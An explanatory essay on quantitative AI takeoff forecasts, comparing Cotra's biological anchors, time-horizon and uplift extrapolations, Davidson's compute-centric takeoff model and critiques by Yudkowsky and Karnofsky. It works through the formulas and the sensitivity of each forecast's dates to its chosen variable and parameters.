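# AI takeoff forecasts and the quantity each one extrapolates

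## What an AI takeoff forecast is made of

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. An AI takeoff forecast estimates when that period will begin and how quickly AI will improve during it. Most forecasters choose a measurable quantity, work out how fast it has been growing, and project the trend to the level at which they think the kind of AI they have in mind will exist.

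The forecast dates have differed widely. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, working for the foundation Open Philanthropy, projected the computing power used to train AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists the median of her forecast as 2052, meaning even odds of arrival by that year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected an AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

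Some of the 25-year gap comes from comparing forecasts of different events. Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, which she defines in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* as AI that could make economic growth ten times faster, about as large a speedup as the industrial revolution caused. A company could well replace its researchers with AI some years before growth figures showed a change that large. Comparing medians also ignores how widely each forecast is spread. According to Epoch AI's table, the 2020 forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 22% chance of not arriving by 2100. Much of the gap is still unexplained, and it probably comes from the choice of what to measure.

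The forecasts of 2020 to 2026 rely mainly on five quantities. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, used to train a model. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person takes. Benchmark scores are results on fixed tests, and indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combine many of them into one scale. Economic forecasters use gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, or the revenue of AI companies. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up human work, so an uplift of 2 means the same work takes half the time. The extrapolated variable, or just the variable, is whichever of these quantities a forecaster projects forward.

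### Timing, speed and milestones

Forecasters answer two questions that are easy to confuse. Timing is the date at which AI reaches a given milestone, and a forecast of that date is called a timeline. Speed is how long AI takes to get from one milestone to a later one. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), gives its timing as 2027. Its speed is about a year from automated coding to superintelligence, according to co-author Eli Lifland in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Either number could change without the other. By December 2025 Lifland's median date had moved later, to mid-2032, but Lifland still gave a 30% chance that the step from automated coding to superintelligence would take less than a year.

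Both answers depend on the milestone, and "superintelligence" is a poor name for one because its meaning varies. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stretches the word to cover an AI that can automate AI research. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses it for an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. The AI Futures Project reserves it for something well beyond that. The milestones below are listed from easier to harder and mostly follow the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

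| Milestone | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | An AI does all the coding of a company's best engineer, far faster and more cheaply |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
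| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | An AI leads the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | An AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | An AI leads the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

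The order of the higher milestones is partly an assumption, because SAR and SIAR concern only AI research, while TED-AI and ASI concern all cognitive work. The AI Futures Project calls its own translation from AI research ability to general cognitive ability very rough. This ordering omits transformative AI because its definition concerns an effect on the economy, and nobody knows how far that effect would lag behind the ability.

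### The five pieces

Nearly every quantitative forecast consists of a variable, a growth law, something the variable grows with, a threshold, and an assumption about feedback.

The growth law is the shape of the curve. It is usually exponential, meaning that every doubling takes the same time. The choice of what the variable grows with, such as calendar time or resources, is easier to overlook. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a simple projection in which time horizons double every fixed number of months, whatever happens to the industry. The AI Futures Project ties time horizons to the resources that go into AI. The two approaches agree as long as those resources keep growing at the old rate. If chip production or investment slows down, the resource-based date moves later, while the calendar-based date does not change.

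The resource in question is usually effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose a company has 3.6 times as much compute as a year ago, and its algorithms now need a third as much compute for the same result. Its effective compute has grown nearly elevenfold. (Those are roughly the yearly figures that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* takes from Epoch AI.)

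What counts as "the same result" depends on how it is measured. Astral Codex Ten notes that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) makes the same point more formally, stating that effective compute is undefined until someone picks a metric of capability. A forecast in effective compute therefore depends on a choice of benchmark, so the variables are less separate than their names suggest.

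The threshold is the value of the variable at which the forecaster considers the milestone reached. It is often the least certain number in the forecast. Lifland and colleagues write that it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They find the threshold much clearer for uplift, but uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon. Forecasters tend to face this trade-off between how well they can measure a variable and how clearly they can define its threshold.

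When AI speeds up AI research, the extrapolated quantity raises its own growth rate. A trend fitted to years in which humans did all the research will then predict too late a date. METR left this feedback out of its simple projection.

### From a trend to a date

With exponential growth and no feedback, the arithmetic is short. A quantity that doubles at a fixed interval grows by a factor of 2 raised to the number of intervals that have passed. Setting the result equal to the threshold and solving for time gives:

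date = now + doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ current value)

A quantity that stands at 1 today and doubles every 6 months will reach a threshold of 64 after six doublings, or 3 years. A threshold 16 times higher, at 1,024, takes four more doublings, or 2 more years. An error in the threshold therefore adds or removes a fixed number of doublings, while an error in the doubling time multiplies the whole wait. If each doubling takes 12 months, the quantity reaches the two thresholds in 6 and 10 years instead of 3 and 5.

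Real forecasts can be almost this simple. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo puts the current uplift from AI in coding at 2 and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. He extrapolates uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means no help, and he puts its doubling time at 5 months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date for the Automated Coder is spring 2028.

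The same formula gives takeoff speed, measured as the time between two milestones. That time is the doubling time multiplied by log2 of the ratio of the later threshold to the earlier one. Today's value cancels, so if AI turns out to be further along than people thought, every milestone moves closer but takeoff is no faster. Evidence for a shorter doubling time makes the forecast milestones earlier and the forecast takeoff faster.

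The subtraction assumes that both milestones lie on one curve, and Tadepalli disputes this for the step from SAR to TED-AI. People with long timelines often hold that other factors limit that step, such as the difficulty of collecting data in fields outside AI research. If they are right, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research are useful for predicting the date of SAR but hardly useful for predicting what follows. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but does not claim to have settled the question. The objection seems sound, at least in that a trend in one skill cannot by itself show how fast the others will follow.

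Because the inputs are uncertain, forecasters often give each one a range, draw values at random many times and collect the resulting dates. The distribution has a long tail of late dates, because a future milestone can't arrive before today but could be delayed by decades. This makes the most likely year earlier than the median. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Forecasters then adjust the model's result using their own judgement. Lifland's December 2025 median of mid-2032, for example, began as a model result of late 2030, which Lifland pushed back mainly to allow for mistakes and limitations in the model.

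### Growth that speeds up

Growth is superexponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling of the toy quantity still takes 6 months, and every later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings would take only 60 months in total (6 months divided by 0.1).

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
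|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 | 36 months | 28 months |
| 1,024 | 10 | 60 months | 39 months |
| About 1 million | 20 | 120 months | 53 months |
| Infinity | No end | Never | 60 months |

On the superexponential curve, raising the threshold makes less and less difference to the forecast date. Raising it from 1,024 to a million delays the date by 5 years under exponential growth but by only about 14 months under superexponential growth. Two forecasters who disagree widely about what an AI needs to automate research can therefore arrive at nearly the same date if they both assume the superexponential curve.

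A curve that reaches infinity makes sense for some variables but not others. No company will ever have infinite compute, so such a curve for training compute has to bend before it gets there. The AI Futures Project argues that infinity is the natural end point for time horizons, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. Lifland and colleagues grant that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the time-horizon trend should be, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions.

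Feedback can also produce the same curve. A standard equation for it is dx/dt = r·x^(1+b), where x is the variable, r sets the pace and b is the strength of the feedback. If b is zero, growth is exponential. If b is positive, each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the last, and x reaches infinity at a finite date. If b is negative, the doublings get longer. The toy case in the table corresponds to a b of about 0.15, so even weak feedback is enough to produce the curve.

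Whether AI research speeds up or slows down depends on whether AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments faster than useful ideas get harder to find. Outcomes in the AI Futures Project's simulations range from going from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to artificial superintelligence (ASI) in a few months to an intelligence explosion that loses momentum and has to wait for more compute. A forecaster who adds feedback to a trend that already curves upwards has to check that the feedback didn't cause the curve, or it will be counted twice.

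### Changing a parameter and changing the variable

A parameter is a number inside the forecast, such as the doubling time or the threshold. Changing it can move the forecast date a long way even when the variable stays the same. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, before the group had introduced uplift or revenue as alternatives to the time horizon. Astral Codex Ten argues that correcting one parameter, the rate of algorithmic progress, would have brought Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast very close to current ones. In the post introducing the *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that most of the work so far had gone into the structure and that the numbers were still very much in flux.

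Changing the variable that a forecast extrapolates means replacing its parameters too. For example, a doubling time for revenue cannot be used to project time horizons. The new variable needs its own current value, growth rate and threshold, and any of these could be wrong. Two forecasts with different variables therefore also have different parameters, and when their dates differ, a reader cannot tell from the dates alone which parameters account for the gap.

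Even a small change of scale can matter. In Kokotajlo's numbers, uplift minus one starts at 1 and doubles every 5 months, so uplift rises from 2 to 20 in 21 months. Uplift itself initially grows at a rate that would double it in 10 months. If uplift kept growing exponentially at that rate, it would need 3.3 doublings to reach 20, which would take 33 months, a year longer solely because the projection doesn't subtract one.

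## Training compute compared with the brain

Training compute is the easiest of the five variables to count, but one of the hardest to set a threshold for. Nobody has trained a transformative AI, so the number of operations it takes is unknown. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, estimates the threshold from the human brain, the one known case of general intelligence, and from the evolution that produced it.

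Cotra asked when an AI project could first afford to train a transformative model. In a 2021 AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, she described this as a single trained model that would amount to transformative AI once it was copied and used everywhere. She needed to know how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms, and when someone could pay for it. That date is only a proxy for when transformative AI will arrive, because a project might have the money but lack the data, or researchers might find a cheaper way to build it.

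### Six estimates of the compute needed

All of Cotra's estimates rely, directly or indirectly, on the computing speed of the brain, which she told Filan was the most important number to get right. She took it from a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, fires about once a second, and Carlsmith's central estimate counts each firing as one to ten operations. Over the whole brain that comes to about 10^15 FLOP per second. The estimate leaves out whatever happens inside the neurons. Synapses outnumber neurons by about a thousand to one, so this matters only if a neuron does more than a thousand times as much computing as a synapse. Critics of the figure usually suspect that the brain does more computing than anyone has noticed.

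She then made six different guesses, which she called anchors, at how the brain's speed translates into training compute.

The lifetime anchor estimates training compute from the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. At about 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in thirty years (about 10^9 seconds). That is ten times what it took to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Cotra thought this estimate was far too low. Human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones (a camera takes more resources than an eye and performs worse), and if so little compute were enough, someone would probably have trained transformative AI already. She chose a median of 10^28 FLOP and gave the anchor a weight of 5%.

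The evolution anchor gives the highest estimate of training compute because it counts all the computation nervous systems have done since the first neurons. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) gives the calculation as about 10^16 seconds, times 10^21 animals alive at any moment, times 10^4 FLOP per second per animal (roughly the rate of a nematode worm's brain), for a total of 10^41 FLOP.

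For the genome anchor, Cotra imagined a model that computes as fast as the brain but has only as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the human genome has bytes. Training it would in effect be a search for the learning program a baby is born with, by a quicker method than natural selection. Her median estimate of the compute this would take was 10^33 FLOP. She gave the anchor little weight because nobody builds models like that.

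Most of the weight, 65%, went to three neural network anchors. These assume a model ten times the size of the brain, running at about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, the time in which a person would take in the same amount of data. A larger model has more parameters and needs more data points to set them. The cost is then:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × seconds per data point × number of data points

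The middle term is the effective horizon length, which is how long a model must act before it gets feedback on its performance. This is about one second for a language model predicting the next word, and ten minutes for a model trained to play StarCraft with feedback only on whether it won. The effective horizon length is a property of the training task and is unrelated to METR's time horizon, which evaluators measure on finished models. Nobody knew which horizon a transformative model would need, so Cotra used three ranges: 1 second to about 17 minutes, 17 minutes to about 12 days, and 12 days to about 30 years. According to Epoch AI, she considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

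She kept back the last 10% of the weight for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

### From an anchor to a date

Three trends bring the required compute within reach.

- Better algorithms halve the compute needed every 2 to 3 years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.
- Cheaper hardware doubles the compute that a dollar buys every 2.5 years. Cotra started from 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020 and expected the improvement to level off after a factor of a million.
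- Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every 2 years, until it nears a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. After that it grows with the economy, at about 3% a year.

The medium-horizon anchor had the most weight, at 30%. A typical data point in its range lasts about nine hours, or 3 × 10^4 seconds, and so takes 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The anchor's median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP is enough for about 10^14 data points. The table applies simplified versions of the three trends to that median, with better algorithms halving the required compute every 3 years and spending growth dropping to 3% in 2040.

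| | 2025 | 2040 | 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^20 |
| Largest budget | $1 billion | $180 billion | $230 billion |
| FLOP a project can afford | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^30 | 5 × 10^31 |
| FLOP the model needs | 10^34 | 3 × 10^32 | 5 × 10^31 |

In 2025, training the model costs over 20 million times as much as a project can spend. A project can afford it by 2048, or by 2043 if better algorithms instead halve the compute required every 2 years, which is still within Cotra's range.

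The other anchors go through the same calculation, with only the threshold changing.

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight | Affordable in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2027 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 2038 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2041 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2048 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 2059 |
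| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2082 |

The dates in the last column are rough, and those for the highest anchors are probably too early because the calculation ignores Cotra's limits on algorithmic gains. Still, anchors that differ by a factor of ten trillion give dates only 55 years apart. A tenfold error in estimating the brain's computation moves the date by 3 years if it falls before 2040, and by 4 years if it falls in the few decades after that.

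Cotra's full model uses a range of values for each anchor instead of a single number. It gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and 47% before 2050, with a median of 2052. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

The weights on the anchors are the most subjective part of the model, but Cotra told Filan that she got a similar median when she weighted all the anchors equally, and again when she used only the three neural network anchors. Equal weights did give quite different probabilities for the next 5 or 10 years, which were the years Open Philanthropy cared about most.

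Changing several inputs together had a much larger effect. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that Cotra's own conservative settings gave a median of 2090 and her aggressive ones 2040, while the chance of transformative AI by 2036 ranged from 2% to 45%. The 50-year gap between these medians, which came from one forecaster extrapolating one variable, is twice the 25-year gap between her main median and the 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues.

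### The 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and a 35% chance by 2036.

Cotra's most important reason for shortening her forecast was a change in the milestone. In 2020 it was a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, including scientific research. Two years later she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting AI would help build everything else. If people would need ten more years to create an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times faster could reduce that to one year. Automating one field should also take a smaller model and shorter training horizons than automating all of them. Cotra had expected long horizons mainly because a transformative model might have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and she no longer thought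 the first such models would need to.

Cotra also corrected the price of compute. Hadshar lists the changes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. A newer chip was 2 to 3 times as powerful as the one Cotra had used, big companies paid 2 to 3 times less than the rental price, and developers were getting about half of a chip's theoretical speed instead of a third. Together these made compute nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed for 2020. In the simplified calculation above, this correction alone moves the medium-horizon date from 2048 to 2044.

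That leaves more than half of the ten-year shift to other causes, mainly the lower bar and the shorter horizons that came with it. Cotra also gave some weight to a feedback loop in which useful AI attracts investment and speeds up research, which Tom Davidson later modeled. Another factor was deep learning's continued improvement with scale. The forecast still extrapolated training compute.

### Other forecasters' numbers in the same model

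The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. About 30 of them answered questions similar enough to the inputs of Cotra's model that Hadshar, working with the institute, could put their answers into the model.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
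|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 (her 2022 figure) | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050 | About 2090 |

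The median moves by forty years even though the variable, the anchors and their weights all come from Cotra. Spending growth accounts for more of the shift than any other input.

Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the questions. The tournament's forecasters were asked for the retail price of chips, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that big companies get. They were also asked about efficiency on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while Cotra was estimating progress towards a transformative model. The disagreement about spending seems more genuine. Cotra estimated what companies would pay if they thought a transformative model was within reach, whereas many of the superforecasters took current costs and added a modest multiplier.

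The superforecasters' forecast of training costs soon proved too low. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the largest training run to date already exceeded their figure for 2024. Both Cotra and the superforecasters underestimated how much compute a dollar would buy, but Cotra was closer. The superforecasters were more aggressive than Cotra only on algorithmic progress, where later measurements favour their forecast.

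They did not believe the model's output either. With their inputs it gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Asked directly, they gave 3.75%, for a milestone defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. Slower trends can't explain that difference, because the 35% already includes them. The superforecasters must have doubted something else, such as the thresholds or the idea that enough compute leads to transformative AI at all. (Their answers weren't wholly consistent. They put the chance of such growth by 2100 at 3%, lower than their figure for 2070.)

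### Whether the brain can supply a threshold

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the whole method. He argues that the date depends on how much compute is available, how fast knowledge about building AI grows, and how much compute an AI needs at each level of knowledge. In his view, only the first can be graphed dependably, and the third is almost entirely unknown and can't be inferred from the brain.

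Yudkowsky's historical example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and expected supercomputers to match it by about 2010, with human-level AI to follow. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky also compares computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either turns computation into thought.

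He adds that an estimate based on today's methods will usually be too high, because researchers look for methods that need less compute. Cotra allows for better algorithms, but he finds this inadequate because he expects researchers to switch to different methods, not just run the same ones more efficiently. He calculates that at her rate, algorithms would have become fifty times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. This would imply that the techniques of 2006, given fifty times the compute, could match anything from 2021, which he finds absurd.

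The essay is a dialogue in which Yudkowsky's imaginary opponents reply, reasonably, that the same reasoning would have led him to tell Moravec to expect AI before 2010. He concedes that the point has some weight. It seems to show that the direction of the error is predictable only when the method whose compute is being estimated would work. Moravec's figure was too low because he estimated the compute needed to run a mind and left out the compute needed to train it.

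Yudkowsky offered few dates of his own. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, mentions an even-odds bet on 2030 that he made without being entirely serious.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the criticisms of Cotra's model but defends a more modest use of it. He is answering sceptics in general and does not name Yudkowsky. He agrees that anyone is unlikely to build transformative AI by the brute-force training whose cost Cotra estimated, and that compute is probably not the only obstacle. Unlike a climate model, which is meant to include every major influence on temperature, Cotra's model leaves out obvious influences on when transformative AI will arrive. But Karnofsky would be surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by the time even an absurdly wasteful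 method became affordable, because people would have had decades to find a better one.

He used this to give, for each year, his own probability and the range outside which he would struggle to understand someone's reasoning.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

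This answers the complaint about false precision. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about thresholds, because the bound holds only if the wasteful method would work. Karnofsky's argument for 2100 rests partly on the evolution anchor, and critics have disputed whether 10^41 FLOP would be enough to rerun evolution. A rerun would also have to simulate the animals' environment. Ahuja and Schmidt collected estimates that include the environment, ranging from 10^45 FLOP, based on the solar energy reaching the Earth, to 10^60 for simulating every molecule. Their own version of the energy calculation gave 2 × 10^40, slightly below Cotra's figure. On the trends used above, a project could not afford 10^45 FLOP until well after 2100.

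So far, the challenge to this estimate has come from forecasts of earlier arrival. Astral Codex Ten places the current debate between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Anyone at the early end of that range puts the probability of arrival by 2036 above 50%, a level Karnofsky had found hard to defend. The brute-force argument gives a latest plausible date. As Karnofsky pointed out, it doesn't show how much sooner a better method might arrive.

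Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) also uses compute as its variable but doesn't compare it with the brain. It uses scaling laws, formulas fitted to past training runs that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. The threshold is the compute at which the error would be so small that a reader could hardly tell the model's writing from a person's, even over a text as long as a research paper. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the default inputs give a median of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance of it by 2050. Those inputs extend historical trends and don't represent what Epoch AI's staff believed overall.

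The 2036 median is 16 years earlier than Cotra's, but not only because of the new threshold. The Direct Approach also used newer data on prices, spending and algorithms. A version of Yudkowsky's question applies here too, because a model whose writing passes for a scientist's may not be able to do the science.

### The inputs against later measurements

Astral Codex Ten compared Cotra's three trends with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and found her close on two of them, spending and the price of compute. She was far off on algorithmic progress, assuming a gain of about 30% a year instead of threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that gain at about sixfold a year.

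Cotra had relied mainly on a study of ImageNet models, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't optimise directly for something that doesn't exist yet. Her argument was reasonable, but she should have adjusted the rate in the other direction, because matching a 2012 image classifier was by then an easy task, the kind on which algorithmic progress looks slowest. She had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research later criticised her for entering the rate as a single value instead of a range, which made the forecast look more certain than it was.

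In the simplified calculation, changing only this rate has a dramatic effect on the medium-horizon anchor.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Medium-horizon model affordable in |
|---|---|
| 1.26-fold (halving every 3 years) | 2048 |
| Threefold | 2032 |
| Sixfold | 2029 |

The two earlier dates assume that the gains continue at the same pace and carry over to a transformative model. They also require dropping Cotra's limits on total algorithmic improvement. For the lifetime anchor, she set the limit at a hundredfold, which improvement of sixfold a year would reach in under three years.

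Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithms have dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Under Cotra's trends, a project could have used about seven times that much by 2026. If algorithms have improved three- to sixfold every year since 2020, a run of 10^26 operations is now equivalent to between 7 × 10^28 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, compared with the 3 × 10^27 that Cotra's trends imply. That puts the models past the median of the lifetime anchor but short of the median of the short-horizon anchor. Economic growth has not sped up tenfold, which counts somewhat against the lifetime anchor, though the economy may be lagging behind.

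Yudkowsky was therefore right that the compute needed would fall faster than Cotra assumed. So far, he has been less right about the reason. Astral Codex Ten notes that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning, and that researchers can still express most of their progress as a multiple of compute. The lack of a new paradigm doesn't refute his expectation of shorter timelines, because he had also argued that AI would come early if deep learning paid off quickly.

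Outsiders who extrapolate raw training compute usually have to estimate how much a company has used, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Someone who overestimates the compute behind a model will underestimate how much the algorithms contributed. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with algorithms contributing more than outsiders estimate, because researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

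## Effective compute when AI speeds up its own development

In Cotra's model, hardware and algorithms improve and spending grows at rates that don't depend on what AI can already do. But if an AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive work comes before one that can do all of it, the earlier AI will attract investment and help build the later one. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) adds this feedback. It still extrapolates effective compute and bases the amount needed on Cotra's anchors, but the growth of effective compute now depends on how much of the work AI can do. The model therefore forecasts a takeoff speed as well as a date.

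Davidson measures takeoff speed as the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from using the AI and could rearrange their work around it within a year if they made that a priority. It also requires enough computing power to run all the copies. The first 20% of tasks is worth about $10 trillion a year, because about half of the $100 trillion world economy goes to labour. Davidson calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary, but AI might reach 5% through a single success such as driving, and by 50% it might already have transformed the economy.

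This period ends when AI reaches about human level, which is where takeoff in the sense used so far begins. Davidson thinks AI would then probably take less than a year to go from matching professionals to far surpassing them at nearly every cognitive task.

### The effective-compute gap

Davidson's best guess is that training the 100% AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the 20% AI, and he finds anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. In his central case, with 2020 algorithms, the 20% AI takes 10^32 FLOP to train and the 100% AI takes 10^36.

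The evidence for the size of the gap is thin and conflicting. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 90,000-fold. He also cites human data that suggest a much smaller gap, in which a 10% bigger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points. If that held far outside the human range, a brain ten times bigger would add about 120 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. A model ten times bigger needs roughly 100 times the training compute, so on this estimate the gap would be about 100-fold.

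The brain comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, and Davidson doubts that AI will progress along one. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he points out that we may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that come nowhere near automating the rest. AI could likewise automate 20% of today's tasks long before it can do them all. But automating only part of a job is hard, because its tasks are tangled together and one person has all the context. An AI that can take over some of a job without much reorganisation may therefore be nearly good enough to do the whole job.

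If algorithms have improved three- to sixfold a year since 2020, a 2026 training run of 10^26 operations still has 20 to 1,400 times less effective compute than Davidson's central figure for the 20% AI.

### Crossing the gap

The effective compute of the largest training run is the efficiency of the algorithms, times the FLOP a dollar buys, times the dollars spent. Davidson assumes that all three grow faster after a "wake-up", when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks and investors realise what it is worth. In his model, companies then triple the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest run each year until that share reaches a cap, while total spending on chips doubles every 3 years. Research budgets also grow. He estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative research spending leads to about 5 doublings in the FLOP a dollar buys, but 1.25 doublings in algorithmic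 efficiency.

AI can also speed up its own development by automating research tasks. If AI takes over half the tasks in a field of research, people can concentrate on the other half, and output doubles even if the AIs only match the people they replace. Running more copies raises output further, until the tasks that still need people limit it. Davidson's best guess for this limit is eight times the original output. In general, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x) and at most 1/(1 − x)^3. Automating 20% of tasks gives a factor of 1.25 to 2, and 75% gives 4 to 64, so most of the acceleration comes late in the process of automation.

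| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple trends, no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model, no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model, with help from AI | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

The full model without AI help is slower than the simple trends because it includes more bottlenecks. The simulations are faster than the best-guess case for two reasons. Davidson excluded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which reduced the median gap to about 2,000-fold. In some simulations, AI research is also easier to automate than other work, so AI is already speeding up its own development by the time it can do 20% of all tasks.

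The middle 80% of the simulations range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Davidson's own range is wider, from about four months to 20 years, with the same median of three years. He allowed for sudden jumps in ability, which the model leaves out, and for delays in putting AI to use. All these figures assume that full automation arrives by 2100.

The median date for the 100% AI is 2043, while Davidson gives 2053 for Cotra's model. He attributes about 6 years of the difference to help from AI and about 2 to faster growth in spending. Takeoff speed depends most on the compute needed to train the 100% AI, then on the size of the gap, and then on the returns to software research and the efficiency lost when many researchers work in parallel. Lowering the median compute requirement from 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP moves the date to 2034 and shortens the median takeoff to 1.7 years.

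If the 100% threshold stays fixed, widening the gap makes takeoff slower but full automation earlier, because the 20% AI takes less compute, arrives sooner and has longer to help with AI development. Someone who thinks the 100% AI is very hard to build therefore can't cite a gradual takeoff as a reason to expect it late.

Davidson followed Cotra in assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles only every 2.5 years. He called this conservative, and it now looks badly out of date. Epoch AI's recent figures imply that effective compute is growing nearly elevenfold a year, a rate that would cross a 10,000-fold gap in less than 4 years without help from AI. In Davidson's simulations, help from AI makes the crossing about 2.5 times faster, which would cut that to about a year and a half. Both estimates assume that spending keeps growing at its recent pace, which it can't do indefinitely.

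### When software progress sustains itself

For the effect of research on algorithms, Davidson uses a research production function, an equation giving the rate of progress from the work that goes into it. The economist Charles Jones introduced this form in 1995 to describe new ideas in general:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

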